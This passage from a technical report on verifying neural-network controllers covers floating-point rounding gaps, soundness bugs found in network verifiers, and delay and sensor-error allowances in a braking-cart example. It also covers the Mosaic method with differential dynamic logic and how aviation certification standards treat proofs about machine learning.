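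Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation covers the deployed network if the machine always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier matches the machine's order, precision and rounding. This is easier to arrange on a dedicated controller than on a graphics processor. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error is easier to bound.

Verifying the controller's program code directly would avoid the gap, but the tools are not ready. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight software verifiers on 912 C programs containing whole neural networks or parts of them. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%. One test program shows how code can differ from the formula it implements. The activation x/(1 + |x|) never falls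 as x rises, but in single precision, raising x from 15 to 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier is a large program, and a bug can make it report a false statement as proved. Such bugs are hard to notice unless somebody finds a counterexample. In the 2023 round of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, the tool Marabou reported every case in one benchmark as verified. No other tool found a counterexample to any of them, and the organisers only later traced the result to a problem with an external solver.

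Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built test cases with known answers. They trained 26 classifiers to be robust almost everywhere except at chosen points, then kept the 206 counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. Any tool that verifies one of these cases has a bug. Three did:

- **α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT** wrongly verified cases with average-pooling layers. Both use the same library for computing bounds, which assumed that the pooling windows never overlap. Its developers have fixed the error.
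- **The 2023 version of Marabou** wrongly verified all the cases for one tanh network and nearly all of those for two vision transformers. The cause is unknown.

Because of the shared library, agreement between two tools is weak evidence unless their code is independent. However, no tool made a mistake on the benchmark's plain fully connected ReLU networks, which are the closest to typical energy functions. The benchmark doesn't test the code that bounds gradients or multiplies them by the dynamics, where an energy-function verifier has more opportunities for error.

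Engineers can plant their own counterexamples there. A verifier for the cart should reject both network A and h = d − v²/(2b) with b = 4.00001.

Tolerances can cause the opposite mistake. VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples that broke a condition only within a small numerical tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Cart network B, which has no margin, could have been both proved and refuted in this way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a counterexample now overrides another tool's proof only if it breaks the condition with no tolerance at all. The reference calculation still rounds, so results this close to the boundary can depend on the software version.

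### Proofs that a small program can check

Proof-producing verifiers, such as dReal, write out a proof that a much smaller, independent program can check. For network B, the proof only adds up the inequalities in each of the two cases. In the slow region, v ≤ 4 and 4 − v < 0 add up to 4 < 4, which is impossible, and the fast region similarly gives 8 < 8. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every speed and that the additions are right, which it can do in exact arithmetic.

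For larger networks, the proof is a tree of cases. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction. Isac and colleagues added proofs of this kind to Marabou in 2022. A record for α,β-CROWN would have to list every box, of which there can be tens of millions, and justify its bound. But even a check that the boxes cover the domain would have caught the error that Yang and colleagues found in the 2023 verification code.

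Only some of this work applies to energy functions:

| Test or tool | What it covers | Energy-function conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| SoundnessBench | Robustness of classifiers | No |
| LSNC-ReLU, a VNN-COMP benchmark | Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor whose dynamics are a ReLU network | Yes, for the learned dynamics |
| Proofs from Marabou | ReLU networks with linear constraints | Only if the dynamics are also piecewise linear |
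| Proofs from dReal | Formulas with tanh, sines and products | Yes, for small networks |
| Murray's rounding bound | Robustness of classifiers | No |

A checker also can't verify that the formula describes the actual machine. If the engineer types 5 instead of 4 for the brake limit, the proof will still be valid, but the cart may crash.

### Delay and measurement error

A continuous-time proof assumes that the controller acts on the current state and that its command takes effect at once. Suppose the cart is coasting at 8 m/s and reaches the edge of the set h = d − v²/8 ≥ 0, 8 m from the wall. If the brake responds 0.1 s late, the cart travels another 0.8 m. It then needs 8 m to stop but has only 7.2 m, so it hits the wall at about 2.5 m/s.

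The delay includes everything between a change in the state and the machine's response: the wait for the next control cycle, the computation, and the time the actuator takes to react. A simple correction is to apply h to the state the cart will have reached when the command takes effect. For a coasting cart, this gives

h = d − 0.1v − v²/8.

The required distance at top speed is now 8.8 m. A cart that was already braking needs less, but the controller can use the shorter distance only if it keeps track of the commands it has sent.

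*Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) models the delay in its proof as a game. The controller picks an acceleration, and an opponent then decides how long the system runs before the controller can act again, up to a limit T. A strategy is safe only if it works for every choice the opponent can make. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) accounts for time steps and limited numerical precision but does not cover neural networks.

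Measurement errors require further allowances. If the speed reading can be 0.1 m/s too low, the controller has to plan for v + 0.1 m/s, and if the distance reading can be 0.2 m too high, it has to subtract 0.2 m from that reading. The table adds the allowances one at a time.

| Allowance added | Required distance when the reading is 8 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0 m |
| 0.1 s delay | 8.8 m |
| Speed reading up to 0.1 m/s too low | 9.0 m |
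| Distance reading up to 0.2 m too high | 9.2 m |
| Brake delivers only 3.6 m/s² | 10.1 m |

Extra distance isn't enough for a ReLU function in a safety filter, because a small error near a kink can make the filter use the wrong slope. For example, a cart on the edge of network B's set, moving at 3.95 m/s, has to brake at 3.95 m/s² to stay in the set. If the sensor reads 4.05 m/s, the filter uses the slope of the fast region and, with α = 1, requires braking at only 2.1 m/s². The true h then falls at almost 2 m/s. A robust filter has to choose a command that satisfies the condition for every state consistent with the reading, so here the command must satisfy it for both slopes.

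Yang and colleagues avoided fixed allowances by including the state estimator in the proof. This requires a formula for what the sensor measures, which usually doesn't exist for a camera image. Abate describes AI components in such systems as black boxes that engineers know only through their inputs and outputs. A bound on a vision network's error therefore tends to come from samples, which makes the safety claim statistical and so weaker than a proof.

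### Joining a proof about physics to a check of the network

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving statements about programs that control physical systems. One formula can describe a controller that runs at intervals, the differential equations that apply in between, and the claim that the system stays safe however long it runs. Engineers build the proofs in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The method works well for short, readable controllers but not for networks with hundreds of units.

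Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, divide the work so that the theorem prover never has to analyse the network:

1. Prove that a control envelope is safe. An envelope is a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing among them.
2. Convert the envelope automatically into an arithmetic formula that relates the state to the action.
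3. Use a network verifier to prove that the network's action satisfies the formula at every state in the invariant set.

Their theorem then guarantees that the system with the network in control is as safe as the envelope, with no time limit.

For a cart whose controller runs every T seconds, the invariant set is d ≥ v²/8. Full braking is always permitted. Any other braking u is permitted if the cart can still stop after holding it for T seconds:

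d − vT + ½uT² ≥ (v − uT)²/8.

This assumes the cart is still moving at the end of the interval. With T = 0.1 at 8 m/s, the cart may coast only at 8.8 m or more, the same distance as for the delay above. At 8.4 m, it must brake at about 2 m/s² or more. The network verifier only has to check this inequality for the controller's output. It doesn't need the gradient of any network, because the energy function is a formula and the theorem prover has already covered the physics.

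The inequality is quadratic, though, and most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. The team's algorithm, Mosaic, encloses the quadratic constraints between piecewise linear bounds and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. If the verifier returns a counterexample, an SMT solver can check the original constraint exactly on the region around it, because the ReLU network is affine there.

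Teuber and colleagues applied this to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has six layers of 45 ReLU units, and the previous advice determines which network is used. For an intruder in level flight, they proved two of the eight networks safe, in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network has advised the pilot to climb, then reverses its advice, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. For intruders that climb or descend, a less thorough search found counterexamples even for the two networks proved safe in the level-flight case.

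This is strong evidence that the method can handle networks built for a real application, and that such networks can appear to work well and still be unsafe. The method relies on an envelope that experts had already designed and proved for this problem, so it has no starting point where no such formula is known. Teuber and colleagues suggest using Mosaic to verify neural barrier functions but leave this to future work. Their theorem also assumes a sound network verifier and exact arithmetic, so the gaps due to bugs and rounding remain.

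### What aviation authorities accept

In aviation, certification means that an authority such as EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, approves a product. Developers of ordinary software can already use mathematical proofs in this process. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the airborne software standard DO-178C, lets them replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis, for example to show that code meets its requirements. They must justify that the method is sound and that its assumptions hold, and they must still test the program on its target computer. DO-333 has no guidance on training data or learned models.

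EASA's guidance on machine learning is a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous ones. EASA asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence about the data, the training process and the trained model. Formal methods can contribute evidence that the model is stable and robust. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation (NPA 2025-07) on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

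EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined the role of proofs in a 2023 report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, using the example of a network that estimates how long a mechanical part will last. Collins has also contributed a benchmark of this kind to VNN-COMP. According to Ladner and colleagues, the properties to verify are that small input errors don't change the estimate much, that the estimate moves in the right direction as the readings change, and that it stays within an expected range for given inputs. These properties concern only the network, whereas a claim based on an energy function concerns the whole control loop.

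A joint standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning was still a draft in 2025. It is a process standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, so a proof would be one piece of verification evidence and would not be enough for approval by itself. The status of both the standard and EASA's proposal may have changed since.

Under any of these documents, a proof about the cart would support only part of the safety case. It could show that the software always requests enough braking. Brake tests on wet and dry ground would have to support the figure of 4 m/s², and measurements of the computer and actuator would have to support the 0.1 s delay.

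There appears to be no published hardware trial, and no certified product, that relies on a fully verified neural energy function. The closest cases are the Unitree G1 robot, whose controller nobody verified, and the quadrotor with lidar, whose proof uses a quadratic energy function rather than a neural one and applies to a simulated machine.
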